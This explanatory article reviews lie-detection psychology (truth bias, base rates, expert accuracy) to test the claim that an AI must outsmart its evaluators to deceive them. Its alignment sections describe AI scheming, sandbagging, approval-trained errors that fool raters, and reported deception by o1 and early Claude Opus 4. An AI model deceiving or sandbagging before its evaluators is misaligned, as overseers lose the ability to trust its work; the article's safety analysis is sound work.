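# Human lie detection and whether an AI must be smarter than its evaluators to deceive them

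## What is the claim that an AI must outsmart its evaluators to deceive them?

Human lie detection is the ability to judge, without a polygraph or other aid, whether someone is telling the truth. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly by showing people recordings of liars and truth-tellers and asking them which is which. Their results have lately come up in an argument about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could deceive the people checking it while still being less intelligent than they are. Before a company releases an AI system, its staff read the system's answers, check its work and watch what it does in tests. A system that misled them could pass those checks when it should have failed.

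Some people think an AI mostly can't deceive evaluators who are smarter than it is. *Why do so many think deception in AI is important?*, a question posted on the internet forum LessWrong, argues that while an AI is less intelligent than people, its "deceptive tactics will likely be caught by smarter humans", much as adults see through a five-year-old's lies and find them sad or cute rather than alarming. The author adds that an AI more intelligent than people would have little use for deception. People who want to clear a forest use bulldozers rather than trick the chimpanzees living there, and an AI that wanted control of the electricity grid could simply hack into it. On this view, deception doesn't deserve much attention whether an AI is less or more intelligent than people.

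The second half doesn't account for an AI that is very capable but still needs people's permission to run. Misleading them might be the easiest way for it to get that permission. But the psychology bears on the first half, which needs some definitions before anyone can test it.

### Lies, deception and evaluators

Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies when they make a statement to someone else that they believe is false, intending the other person to believe it. The lie doesn't have to work, so a girl who falsely says she has no homework has lied even if nobody believes her. The statement doesn't have to be false either. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Unknown to him, the comrade is there,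 so he has lied even though his interrogators end up with a true belief.

Deception is behaviour that produces a false belief in another and occurs because it produces that belief, whether or not a mind intends it. Unlike a lie, deception has to succeed, but it doesn't require a false statement. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. If John concludes that she hasn't seen him, Mary has deceived him without lying. An evaluator who checked each sentence for truth would find nothing wrong with her answer.

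The word "because" in the definition separates deception from plain error. A language model (a program that learns to produce text from a very large amount of writing) may repeat a popular misconception just because it is common in that writing. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) contrasts this with a system that favours a false statement because it is expected to mislead. An intermediate case, important for AI, can arise when people rate a system's answers and training strengthens whatever they rate highly. False answers will tend to survive this training if they look right. Nobody planned this, and perhaps the system has no plan either, but it now gives those answers because answers like them fooled the raters. This is deception under the definition used here, in the same sense that an edible butterfly deceives birds by resembling a poisonous one.

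*AI Deception* (2025) uses a broad definition of deception, drawn in part from the study of animal signals. Under it, a system deceives if its signals lead a receiver to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system, whatever its intentions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) defines deception more narrowly, as one agent's attempt to mislead another with untrue information, so neither Mary nor the butterfly would count as deceiving. The broad definition has the practical advantage that it can be applied without settling what a language model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that this is hard to settle because a model's apparent beliefs shift with the text it is given, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Evaluators can therefore know that a system misled someone without knowing whether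 it lied.

An evaluator is a person, group or model that judges whether an AI system's statements, work or conduct can be trusted. The definition includes models because developers now routinely use one AI system to check another.

### Two claims about intelligence

The *necessity claim* is that a deceiver can succeed only if it is more intelligent than its target. The weaker *advantage claim* is that a deceiver is more likely to succeed the more intelligent it is relative to its target. Under the advantage claim, a deceiver can still have a substantial chance of fooling a more intelligent target.

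One genuine case of a less intelligent party deceiving a more intelligent one refutes the necessity claim but not the advantage claim, just as one loss to a weaker chess player doesn't show that skill makes no difference in chess. Refuting the advantage claim would require comparing many pairs of deceivers and targets, holding their information and practice fixed, and finding that the deceivers' success rate stays flat or falls as *d* rises.

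The LessWrong author wrote "likely", so the post makes a weaker necessity claim, that *p* is small but not zero when the AI is less intelligent than its evaluators. A single counterexample can't refute that claim, so what matters is how often deception succeeds. Even a low success rate may not be reassuring if the AI can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. If the evaluators recognise the first failed attempt as deception and shut the system down, the chance of any success before the shutdown is only 1%, because the first attempt would have to succeed. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether evaluators can tell a failed deception from an honest mistake.

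"Intelligent" also needs a definition. General intelligence is the ability to reason, learn and solve problems across many subjects. It is easy to confuse with two other things that help a deceiver, skill at a particular task and information. A card cheat who has practised a single false deal for ten years doesn't have to be smarter than a physicist to cheat one. A child who has peeked at a forbidden toy knows that it peeked, and an adult who was out of the room doesn't, however clever the adult is. Similarly, an AI system that has run twenty experiments and written up only the best one has information that a reader of the write-up lacks.

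Both claims are about general intelligence. Someone could defend the necessity claim by saying that every successful deceiver has superior "intelligence at deceiving", but the claim would then be true by definition and useless for its original purpose, which was to let evaluators conclude from a system's general abilities that it can't be fooling them.

The butterfly deceives birds under the broad definition used here, but this may not refute the necessity claim. A defender can fairly reply that birds are not evaluators, because they aren't looking for fraud and have no means of investigating it. The version of the claim worth arguing about concerns targets who know that deception is possible and are checking for it.

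### Do adults catch five-year-olds?

Psychologists have tested something close to the LessWrong author's example. *Detecting Deception in Children* (Gongola, 2016) combined 45 experiments in which 7,893 adults judged true and false statements by 1,858 children aged 3 to 15. In one common design, a researcher puts an exciting toy behind a child, tells the child not to look, and leaves the room. When the researcher returns and asks whether the child looked, most children lie. Adults then watch short videos of these interviews and decide whether each child is telling the truth.

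The adults averaged 54.3% correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 59.7% of the true statements but only 49.4% of the lies. They judged younger children somewhat more accurately. They were right about 60% of the time for ages 3 to 5, 57% for ages 6 to 9 and 52% for ages 10 to 15. Gongola calls the age comparison exploratory because each group had only a handful of experiments and the difference just missed statistical significance.

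So adults misjudged roughly four in ten statements by children who are supposed to be easy to read. This counts against the necessity claim, because adults who were looking for lies judged about half of all the children's lies to be true. It doesn't quite refute the claim, because a judge who has to pick one of two answers may be guessing, and someone who guesses "true" doesn't necessarily believe the lie. The weak trend with age is in the direction the advantage claim predicts, but older children differ from younger ones in many ways besides intelligence.

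These adults mostly watched strangers in interviews that tended to last less than a minute, and they couldn't ask questions or check facts. A parent, by contrast, can check whether any biscuits are missing. In some of the toy experiments, the researcher also asked the child to guess what the toy was, and a child who denied looking but then named Buzz Lightyear revealed the lie. If adults at home do catch most of a five-year-old's lies, the most likely reason is that they know nearly everything about the child's world. People evaluating an AI system can't assume they have that advantage in information.

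### Why the claim matters for alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people want them to. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed handing much of this research to AI. People would first build a system that is sufficiently aligned and good enough at alignment research, then use its work to align more capable systems. Leike argued that the first system need not be smarter than the best human experts, because machines work faster and can try more things in parallel. His other reason was that "evaluation is often easier than generation". He finds it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea is promising than to think of one.

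*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which Agent 0 helps to produce the evidence that Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on up to systems far beyond human ability. The plan requires that Agent 0 is not scheming, which the paper defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If Agent 0 were scheming, it could undermine the research on which every later agent's safety depends.

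If the necessity claim were true, an Agent 0 no more intelligent than its evaluators could not deceive them. They could therefore trust its apparent honesty, and deception would not threaten the first step.

Leike doesn't argue this. He discusses how hard it is to recognise good work, and says the plan depends on people being able to recognise a good proposal, possibly with help from AI they trust. He comes closer in a later essay, *Alignment is not solved* (2026), where he writes that people will be able to "read and understand" what a human-level automated researcher is doing, since alignment is their own field. But the same essay reports high rates of deception in OpenAI's o1 and record rates in early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, most of which Anthropic reduced before release. Evaluators caught that behaviour, so it doesn't refute the claim that an AI must outsmart its evaluators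 to deceive them. Still, Leike treats deception by such models as something to measure and train away, which would be wasted effort if their level of intelligence ruled it out.

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more explicit about the danger. He adopts Leike's goal and defines it as AI that does alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. (Even if an AI must be smarter than its evaluators to deceive them, that would offer no protection against AI above that level.) He distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it, for instance by studying how the AI behaves across many situations. He is fairly optimistic about research that experiments or formal proofs can check, but less so about conceptual work, where people have little to rely on except thinking hard.

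Carlsmith argues that scheming makes all of this harder. An employer who suspects sabotage must review work much more strictly than one checking for honest mistakes or for an employee's efforts to get a good performance review, and he notes that peer evaluation in fields like physics and biology has rarely had to withstand much sabotage. A scheming AI might also sandbag, or deliberately withhold good work it could do. Sandbagging can deceive evaluators without any false statement if they conclude that mediocre work is the system's best. He sees three possible ways to get past these problems, none of which relies on the AI being too unintelligent to deceive anyone: the first capable systems may turn out not to be schemers, people may detect and prevent scheming, or people may extract useful research from schemers under very strong checks, a prospect that he says "should scare us".

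Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan would be at risk even if Agent 0 were honest and no AI were scheming, because training on human approval concentrates an AI's errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Under the definition above, errors that persist for this reason are deception without intent.

Parts of the plan are already running. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to find training methods that reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception and flattery of the user. On the seven faults for which experienced human researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, although the humans could not revise theirs after seeing results. The agents produced far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them, so benchmarks scored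 the methods, and another copy of the model that wrote the agents' code, Claude Opus 4.8, checked that code for cheating. It is hard to say whether an AI is less intelligent than its evaluators in an arrangement like that, and the answer may differ between parts of the work.

### The objection from human lie detection

The argument against the necessity claim is that people can deceive others without being more intelligent than them, so an AI system at or below the level of its evaluators might be able to as well. In experiments, people tell adults' lies from truths only about 54% of the time, and con artists have fooled experts in the experts' own fields. It is hard to believe that all these liars were more intelligent than the people they fooled. The step from people to AI is the easiest to dispute. A judge in an experiment usually gets a short recording, whereas an AI system's evaluators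 may have months, can rerun its work and can ask it the same question a thousand times. People disagree about how much that changes. Con artists have also had a lifetime of practice on other people, and an AI system of modest general intelligence may or may not have acquired a comparable skill. Even if the argument succeeds completely, it would not refute the advantage claim, because more intelligent evaluators might still catch more deception than less intelligent ones, whether far more or only slightly more.

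## How often do people spot a lie?

Adults judge other adults' lies about as badly as Gongola's adults judged children's. The average of about 54% for adults' lies comes from hundreds of similarly designed experiments, and readers can easily misinterpret it if they don't know what participants had to do.

### The standard experiment

*The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size* (Levine, Daiku and Masip, 2022) describes how researchers usually test lie detection. They film people, called *senders*, who are either lying or telling the truth, and they know which. They edit the recordings and show them to other people, called *judges*, who answer "truth" or "lie" to each one. A judge's score is the percentage of correct answers.

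Levine, Daiku and Masip reanalysed an unusually large experiment in which 50 people both told lies and judged them. Each person answered eight short questions about things like their favourite holiday destination or their parents' jobs, and lied in four answers. Everyone then judged everyone else's answers. The researchers excluded verdicts from friends who already knew the truth, which left 19,348. 55% of these verdicts were correct, and 63% were "truth".

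This design suits a test of the necessity claim because the liars and the judges are the same people. Whenever one person lies to someone more intelligent, that second person also lies to someone less intelligent, so about half of all the lies, ignoring ties, go to a judge who is more intelligent than the liar. If lies worked only on less intelligent judges, at most about half of them could succeed. The published averages imply that judges called about 58% of the lies true. As with the children's lies, some of those verdicts were surely guesses, so this isn't a clean refutation. But even a figure somewhat below half would be hard to reconcile with the necessity claim, because liars would then have to fool nearly everyone less intelligent than themselves.

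### Bond and DePaulo's average

The 54% figure comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of earlier studies. It covers 206 documents dating from 1941 to 2005, in which 24,483 judges assessed 6,651 messages from 4,435 senders. Journals may prefer striking results, which could skew the figure, but accuracy was nearly the same in the 73 unpublished documents as in the published ones.

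In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed one message from each of 16 senders. The typical message lasted 52 seconds, and judges usually both saw and heard it. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges already knew the senders, received training during the experiment or could use an aid such as a polygraph. Judges talked with the senders they assessed in only 33 of the 384 groups of judges. In nearly all the other groups, judges couldn't ask the sender anything.

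Judges classified 54% of messages correctly. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

Results varied little between studies. Among the 292 groups that gave truth-or-lie verdicts, average accuracy ranged from 31% to 73%, but half the groups fell between 50% and 58%, and fewer than one in seven scored above 60%. The extreme results came from groups that made few judgments. The largest study, with 10,304 judgments, found an accuracy of 54.3%. Bond and DePaulo estimate that the standard deviation between studies would be only about 4.5 percentage points without the random variation that comes from testing different judges. They note that researchers sometimes find a detection rate of about 70% and announce a breakthrough, but they think chance is the most likely explanation.

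It is less clear why the average is 54% rather than 50% or 65%. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, suggests on his research page, *Deception and Deception Detection*, that a few people are very bad liars who usually give themselves away, while most people lie quite well. If judges correctly judged 8% of messages every time and guessed at the rest, they would average 54%. But they would also average 54% if every liar gave very slight clues, so the average alone can't show that Levine is right.

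Bond and DePaulo were reluctant to call this ability trivial. They also expressed it as *d*, the difference between how truthful truths and lies seemed to judges, divided by a standard deviation reflecting how much judges differ. The result was about 0.40, which is larger than about 60% of the effects in a collection covering 474 research topics in social psychology.

An accuracy of 54% can be a respectable effect because judges differ so little in accuracy that four points above chance is large compared with the spread between them. Levine, Daiku and Masip are right that nobody should round 54% down to chance, since people do pick up something. But *d* measures how consistently judges as a group beat chance, and a consistent advantage can still be too small to help much in deciding whether a particular statement is a lie.

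### What a verdict of "lie" is worth

The percentage of correct answers depends partly on how readily a judge says "lie". *D-prime* measures how well a judge separates lies from truths regardless of that readiness. Suppose each message gives the judge an impression of dishonesty, and the judge says "lie" when it exceeds some threshold. If the impressions from truths and from lies follow two bell curves of the same width, d-prime is the distance between their centres, in standard deviations.

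In Bond and DePaulo's data, 39% of truths exceed the threshold, so the threshold is 0.28 standard deviations above the centre of the curve for truths. Since 47% of lies exceed it, it is 0.08 above the centre of the curve for lies. The centres are therefore 0.20 standard deviations apart, and the curves overlap by about 92%. A random lie would seem more dishonest than a random truth only about 56% of the time. Bond and DePaulo calculated d-prime separately for each of 207 groups and got an average of 0.24, which is only slightly higher.

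Judges say "lie" after 47% of lies and 39% of truths, so they are about 1.2 times as likely to say it after a lie as after a truth. A verdict of "lie" therefore multiplies the odds that the statement is a lie by about 1.2. If a lie and a truth were equally likely beforehand, the chance of a lie rises from 50% to about 55%.

How reliable a verdict of "lie" is also depends on the *base rate*, the share of statements that are lies. At a base rate of 5%, 2,000 statements would include 100 lies and 1,900 truths. Judges with Bond and DePaulo's average rates would label 47 of the lies and 741 of the truths as lies. Only 47 of their 788 accusations, or about 6%, would be correct. Yet their overall accuracy would rise to about 60%, because most of the statements are true and judges do better on truths.

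| Share of statements that are lies | Judges' overall accuracy | Chance that a statement called a lie is one | Accuracy of always answering "truth" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 6% | 95% |
| 20% | 58% | 23% | 80% |
| 50% | 54% | 55% | 50% |
| 90% | 48% | 92% | 10% |

The last column is a useful check on any claim about accuracy. When 5% of statements are lies, someone who always answered "truth" would be about 35 percentage points more accurate than the judges but would catch no lies.

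Judges could catch more lies by being more suspicious, but they would also mistake many more truths for lies. At this level of discrimination (a d-prime of 0.20), a judge suspicious enough to catch 80% of lies would also call about 74% of truths lies.

### Truth bias and the default to believe

*Truth bias* is the tendency to judge statements true more often than false, whether or not they are true. Bond and DePaulo's judges called about 56% of messages true, although in most of the studies only half were. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) found the same tendency, with people judging 59% to 64% of statements true and reaching 50% to 53% accuracy. Bond and DePaulo used only reports in English, but the bias also appears among Arabic speakers. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews* (2024), 217 Arabic-speaking observers answered "truth" 66%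 of the time. They were right about 79% of the truth-tellers and 47% of the liars.

Levine first thought truth bias was lazy thinking. In his first deception experiment, published in 1990, he and Steven McCornack warned some judges that the senders might be lying. Levine (2021) recalls in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that the warning reduced the bias but didn't remove it. He later came to think the bias is useful and built a theory around it.

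According to truth-default theory, which Levine summarises in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. Usually the possibility of a lie doesn't even occur to them. Levine considers this a good thing because communication would hardly work if people stopped to check every sentence, and because most people are honest most of the time, so believing them usually gives the right answer. But it also makes people easy to fool on the rare occasions when someone does lie.

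If Levine is right, the standard experiment misses the most important step, because researchers ask judges whether each statement is a lie. In *Documenting the Truth-Default*, Clare (2019) found that people seldom assess honesty unprompted. Bond and DePaulo also say that laboratory figures may understate how much people believe in daily life, where they accept much of what they hear without thinking about it.

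### The base-rate model

Truth bias makes overall accuracy depend on how many of the statements are true. Hee Sun Park and Levine turned this into a simple formula in 2001:

accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

By Bond and DePaulo's averages, people judge 47% of statements correctly if every statement is a lie and 61% if every statement is true. Accuracy rises by 1.4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of true statements.

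The formula must hold if accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies stay fixed, but experiments can test whether they do. Judges who hear a lot of lies might notice and become more suspicious. After a first formal test in 2006, *The Effects of Truth–Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) reported three experiments that varied the share of lies, with 120, 205 and 243 participants. In all three, accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of truths, with an average correlation of 0.61. This held for strangers and for people who already knew each other, for judges who took part in the conversation and those who only watched, and whether judges had previously heard truths or lies. Judges in these experiments don't seem to have adjusted much to the number of lies they heard.

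The 54% average is therefore partly a product of how researchers set up their studies. Of Bond and DePaulo's 384 groups, 343 judged equal numbers of lies and truths, which is probably far more lying than most people meet in a normal day. For this reason, Levine and Serota (2025) reanalysed the meta-analysis using truth-default theory in *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research*. They focused on truth bias, the gap between accuracy for truths and for lies (the "veracity effect"), and the consequences of the even split. Reweighting the results to reflect a higher share of truths raises overall accuracy, but the judges still mistake more than half of the lies for truths.

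In an experiment with AI judges, changing the judges' bias was much easier than improving their accuracy. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, asked four language models to judge 700 statements from published datasets, giving them the core principles of one of seven theories of deception at a time. Across all 39,200 judgments, the models were right 54.6% of the time, almost exactly the human average. Depending on the theory, the share of statements they called true ranged from 32% to 88%, but their accuracy ranged only from 51% to 59%. Giving them relevant passages from the theorists' writings did not significantly change their accuracy.

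Models that followed truth-default theory were among the most accurate, at 57.9%. But about 59% of the statements were true, so a program that always answered "truth" would have done slightly better. (In fairness to the theory, it holds that people catch lies mainly through evidence and confessions, and the models had neither.)

### A default or a sensible guess?

Street (2015), in *ALIED*, offers a different explanation of truth bias. In his Adaptive Lie Detector account, people use information about the particular statement, such as how detailed it is or whether the speaker has confessed, and information about the situation, such as how often people lie in it. When the statement offers few useful cues (features of speech or behaviour that differ between lies and truths), people rely more on what they know about the situation. Since most people tell the truth most of the time, the best guess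 is usually "truth".

On this account people don't believe by default, and they would guess "lie" in a setting where they expected lies. Street predicts that accuracy would then rise, rather than fall, as the share of lies rises. The experiments described above don't settle this, because changing how many lies people hear isn't the same as changing how many they expect.

Some good evidence supports Street's view. In experiments he ran with Daniel Richardson, judges who could answer "unsure" showed less truth bias than judges who had to choose between truth and lie, which suggests that many verdicts of "truth" are guesses. Other researchers found that suspicious people judged about as many statements to be lies when they were also doing a demanding task as when they weren't. This counts against any theory that people believe automatically and need mental effort to doubt, and most clearly against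 an older and stronger theory that people can't help believing a statement at first. Street isn't sure that Levine's version implies that doubting takes more effort than believing.

He also complains that truth-default theory's list of triggers for suspicion is open-ended. If anything that leads someone to say "lie" counts as a trigger, it is hard to see what result could refute the theory.

Street's account has difficulties too. He concedes that it doesn't explain how people choose between different kinds of background knowledge or combine them. Levine also reports that he has never seen a bias towards "lie" in his own data, even when he made people suspicious. Street can answer that a warning in a laboratory may not outweigh a lifetime of mostly honest conversation, but this answer also makes his account harder to refute. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (2025) presents a more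 direct problem. It reports three preregistered studies (the researchers fixed their plans in advance) in which people who thought others were generally trustworthy were no more likely to judge statements true. If truth bias were a guess based on beliefs about how honest people are, one would expect at least some relationship, though general trust may be too vague a belief to affect a specific guess.

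The two theorists have since compared their accounts in a joint paper, *Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024). Both already agreed that behaviour usually provides very little evidence of whether someone is lying.

Their disagreement affects how to read the 53% of lies that Bond and DePaulo's judges called true. If many of those verdicts were guesses, fewer than 53% of the lies produced a false belief, and the experiments overstate how often lying works. If people outside the laboratory rarely consider that someone might be lying, the experiments understate it. Both could be true, but the necessity claim is about evaluators who are looking for lies, as the judges were, so guessing is the more relevant problem here.

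### What the average leaves out

Most of these experiments lack several things that might help a judge. One is long acquaintance, because Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which the judges already knew the senders. In their sample, judges with some earlier exposure to a sender were 56% accurate, compared with 52% for judges with none. Outside their sample, they report that long-term acquaintances also score within a few points of 50%. Knowing someone well may make a judge more trusting as well as better informed.

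The studies also involve little questioning. Judges who talked with the sender themselves called 65% of messages true and were no more accurate than onlookers. But ordinary conversation is a weak test of how much well-chosen questions can help people spot lies.

Bond and DePaulo report that accuracy is also close to 50% for high-stakes lies. This bears on a frequent objection that the lies in these studies are trivial, since more than half the groups of senders had no particular incentive to be believed. They found that senders with more to gain from being believed looked less honest, whether they were lying or telling the truth. Motivation made lies slightly easier to detect in controlled comparisons, but it made no clear difference across the literature as a whole.

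Researchers also usually tell senders when to lie. Some of those senders would avoid lying if they could, while a liar outside the laboratory can choose the moment, the topic and the most trusting target. Senders in experiments are therefore probably easier to catch than people who lie by choice.

Most seriously, these experiments leave out checkable facts. Judges have to decide on the spot, usually without knowing what the sender stands to gain, and they can't look anything up or ask anyone else. Bond and DePaulo name this as their main reservation about the research. When people describe how they discovered a lie in their own lives, they rarely mention how the liar behaved at the time. They say they learned the truth days, weeks or even months later, from physical evidence or from someone else.

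## Do professionals and cleverer people detect lies better?

Most of the judges behind the 54% average were college students. Police officers and customs officials do no better when they watch the same recordings, even though they hear many more lies than students do and have stronger reasons to catch them. Very few studies have measured judges' intelligence, and those found that more intelligent judges were no more accurate either.

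### Professionals and laypeople

Bond and DePaulo counted as experts anyone whose occupation exposes them to lies, including detectives, psychiatrists, polygraph examiners, job interviewers, auditors and criminals. In 19 studies, experts and other people judged the same messages, which is the fairest comparison because neither group gets easier liars. The experts did slightly worse, by 0.025 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.105 in the other people's favour to 0.055 in the experts' favour. A typical judge assesses only 16 messages, so luck alone gives people's scores a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. If that is the standard deviation, even the result in the interval most favourable to the experts puts them less than one point ahead.

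Across the literature, experts averaged 54.5% accuracy and everyone else 53.3%, though the two groups mostly judged different messages. The gap shrank to about half a point when Bond and DePaulo adjusted for differences between the studies, such as whether judges could hear the sender as well as see them. Experts were a little more suspicious, calling 52% of messages true, compared with 56% for other people. This may have less to do with their training than with whom they judged. Students in these experiments often judge students from their own university, whereas professionals rarely judge their peers, and Bond and DePaulo suggest that people are reluctant to see someone like themselves as a liar.

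Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, found much the same result across 108 studies with 16,537 participants. Professionals averaged 55.5% accuracy and laypeople 54.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across 13 studies, the correlation between experience and accuracy was −0.08, so more experienced judges did slightly worse, if anything. Across four studies, the correlation between education and accuracy was 0.03. Confidence didn't predict accuracy either.

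One likely reason that years of practice make no difference is that the job gives poor feedback. A customs officer who lets a smuggler through usually never finds out, and can easily forget a traveller who looked nervous but turned out to be innocent.

Aamodt and Custer also warn that the experiments may be testing the wrong thing. In real investigations, people often suspect a lie because a story doesn't make sense or contradicts what someone else has said, and short recordings of strangers give them little chance to notice either. If police skill is largely the ability to notice contradictions, these studies would not measure that skill.

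### Tests of intelligence

Education is a poor stand-in for intelligence, and four studies aren't many. In the most direct test, *You can't kid a kidder* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2012), 51 adults played a competitive game in which they made true and false statements to one another and judged everyone else's. Neither the players' measured intelligence nor their measured emotional ability was related to how well they detected lies or how well they told them.

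With 51 people, though, a correlation has to be about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from intelligence. It does make a very large benefit unlikely, at least within the range of intelligence found among volunteers for a psychology experiment.

Among the same players, those who were better at lying did tend to be better at detecting lies. The researchers' later article, *Deceptively simple* (2013), describes this as a "deception-general" ability that seems to be independent of intelligence. If this is right, someone could be unusually good at both without being unusually clever.

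People's overall emotional intelligence, roughly the ability to recognise and manage emotions, made no difference to how well they detected lies in *Will Get Fooled Again* (Baker, Ten Brinke and Porter, 2013). The study's 116 participants watched 20 videos in which someone pleaded for the return of a missing relative, and half of the people pleading were responsible for the disappearance. Participants who scored highly on one component of emotional intelligence, which covers expressing and perceiving emotion and feeling empathy, did worse than average. The videos upset them more, which statistically accounted for at least some of their poorer performance.

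Live Science's *Emotionally Intelligent People Are Bad at Spotting Liars* reports that participants rated their own emotional intelligence, and that those with high ratings tended to overestimate how well they could spot liars. The study is therefore better evidence about people who think they are good with emotions than about people who are. Such overconfidence could also explain how a trait that usually helps in dealing with people might make someone easier to fool.

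There is little other direct evidence. Stewart, Wright and Atherton note in *Deception detection and truth detection* that little research has examined which cognitive and emotional abilities help people judge high-stakes lies. Nobody appears to have run the experiment needed to test the necessity claim, which would measure the intelligence of many liars and judges, pair them up and see how success varies with the gap between them.

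### How much judges differ at all

If judges barely differ in their ability to detect lies, then neither intelligence nor any other trait can make much difference to that ability, whether or not anyone has measured the trait.

In *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), Bond and DePaulo used 247 samples to estimate how much judges differ in ability. This is difficult because judges' scores vary a lot even if their abilities don't. Suppose 41 judges each assess 16 messages, as in a typical study, and each has a 54% chance of judging any message correctly. About three of them will still score 75% or more, and a researcher who saw only the scores might conclude that these three are unusually good at detecting lies.

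Bond and DePaulo worked out how much variation luck would produce on tests of each length and removed it from the variation they observed, which left an estimate of how much people really differ. They did this for judges' accuracy and for their readiness to believe people. In the same way, they estimated how much senders differ in how detectable their lies are and in *sender credibility*, which is how far a person tends to be believed whether lying or telling the truth.

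| What varies | Standard deviation, in percentage points | Share of lies believed when it is one standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's ability to tell lies from truths | 0.80 | 52% |
| Judge's readiness to believe | 5.13 | 58% |
| How detectable the sender is | 5.49 | 48% |
| Sender's credibility | 11.58 | 65% |

Whether people believe a lie depends far more on the liar than on the person judging it. The last column starts from the average of 53% of lies believed and assumes that each factor shifts belief in lies and belief in truths by the same amount. On the same assumption, and if the four factors are independent, the sender's credibility accounts for about 70% of the real variation in whether people believe a lie, and the judge's ability accounts for about 0.3%.

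A standard deviation of 0.80 points is too small for an ordinary experiment to identify the better judges. Each judge would have to assess nearly 4,000 messages before differences in ability explained half of the variation in scores.

This tightly limits how much intelligence could help. Even if intelligence were the only reason some judges were better than others, a judge two standard deviations above average, smarter than about 98% of people in the sample, would be right about 55.6% of the time instead of 54%. But the limit applies only to the kinds of people and tasks in these studies. Students are more alike in intelligence than people in general, and a judge far outside the human range might notice things that none of them can.

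Bond and DePaulo's estimate is also hard to reconcile with Wright and colleagues' finding that good liars are good detectors, because a trait that barely varies can't correlate much with anything in a sample of 51. Live games may bring out differences that recordings don't, or the correlation may have been due to chance. A larger repeat of the experiment would help to show which.

### Do cleverer people lie better?

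Since so much depends on the sender, intelligence might matter more for telling lies than for catching them. *More intelligent extraverts are more likely to deceive* cites an argument by Aldert Vrij and colleagues that fluent speech, originality and quick thinking all help a liar, and intelligence is linked to at least some of these. It also cites evidence that people with high general intelligence are better at faking answers to a personality questionnaire to match what an employer wants.

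In *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?*, Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues (2023) asked 400 people to make two true statements and two false ones, half spoken and half written. The researchers had the statements assessed for credibility and tested participants' verbal fluency, executive functions (such as the ability to suppress an automatic response) and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). Only fluid intelligence was associated with more credible lies, and only in spoken statements.

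This is some support for the advantage claim. But the researchers tested several abilities against two kinds of statement, so one relationship could have turned up by luck. Wright and colleagues found no link between intelligence and lying, although their sample was much smaller. If the effect is real, it might arise because speakers have to invent a story on the spot, while writers have more time to think. In Bond and DePaulo's 2006 data, judges found prepared lies a little harder to detect than unprepared ones, so a less quick-witted liar may make up some of the difference by planning.

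It is also unclear whether intelligence explains much of how credible a person seems. People may seem honest because of a relaxed manner or a friendly face, which help them just as much when they are telling the truth. A person two standard deviations above average in credibility would get away with about 76% of their lies, and nothing in the research suggests that such a person must be unusually intelligent.

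### Exceptional lie detectors

Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions, and his colleague Maureen O'Sullivan argued for decades that a few people are very good at catching liars. In 1991 they reported that US Secret Service agents did clearly better than chance, while several other professional groups did not. *A Few Can Catch a Liar* (1999), which they wrote with Mark Frank, reported that two law-enforcement groups and a group of clinical psychologists with a special interest in deception were highly accurate at judging whether people on videotape were lying about their opinions.

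Ekman and O'Sullivan later looked for individuals who were at least 80% accurate, and called them "truth wizards". They reportedly tested about 20,000 people and found about 50.

Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal replied in 2007 that luck could explain the wizards' scores. On a test of ten videos, someone with a true accuracy of 54% has about a 9% chance of getting at least eight right. Out of 20,000 such people, roughly 1,800 would score that high on one test, about 160 on two in a row, and about 14 on three. Whether 50 wizards is surprising therefore depends on how many tests they took and what score they needed on each. Bond and Uysal also said that the testing fell short of normal standards for measuring ability. O'Sullivan answered that they were criticising an early description of a project still under way, and that such experts exist but are rare.

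Testing high scorers again should show whether they were gifted or just lucky, because lucky people should fall back towards 54%. Gary Bond (2008), who is not the Charles Bond of the meta-analyses, did this with students and law-enforcement staff, who watched statements by paroled felons. Two people, both correctional officers, scored over 80% in the first assessment and 90% in the second. They showed little bias towards either answer, so they weren't simply calling everyone a liar.

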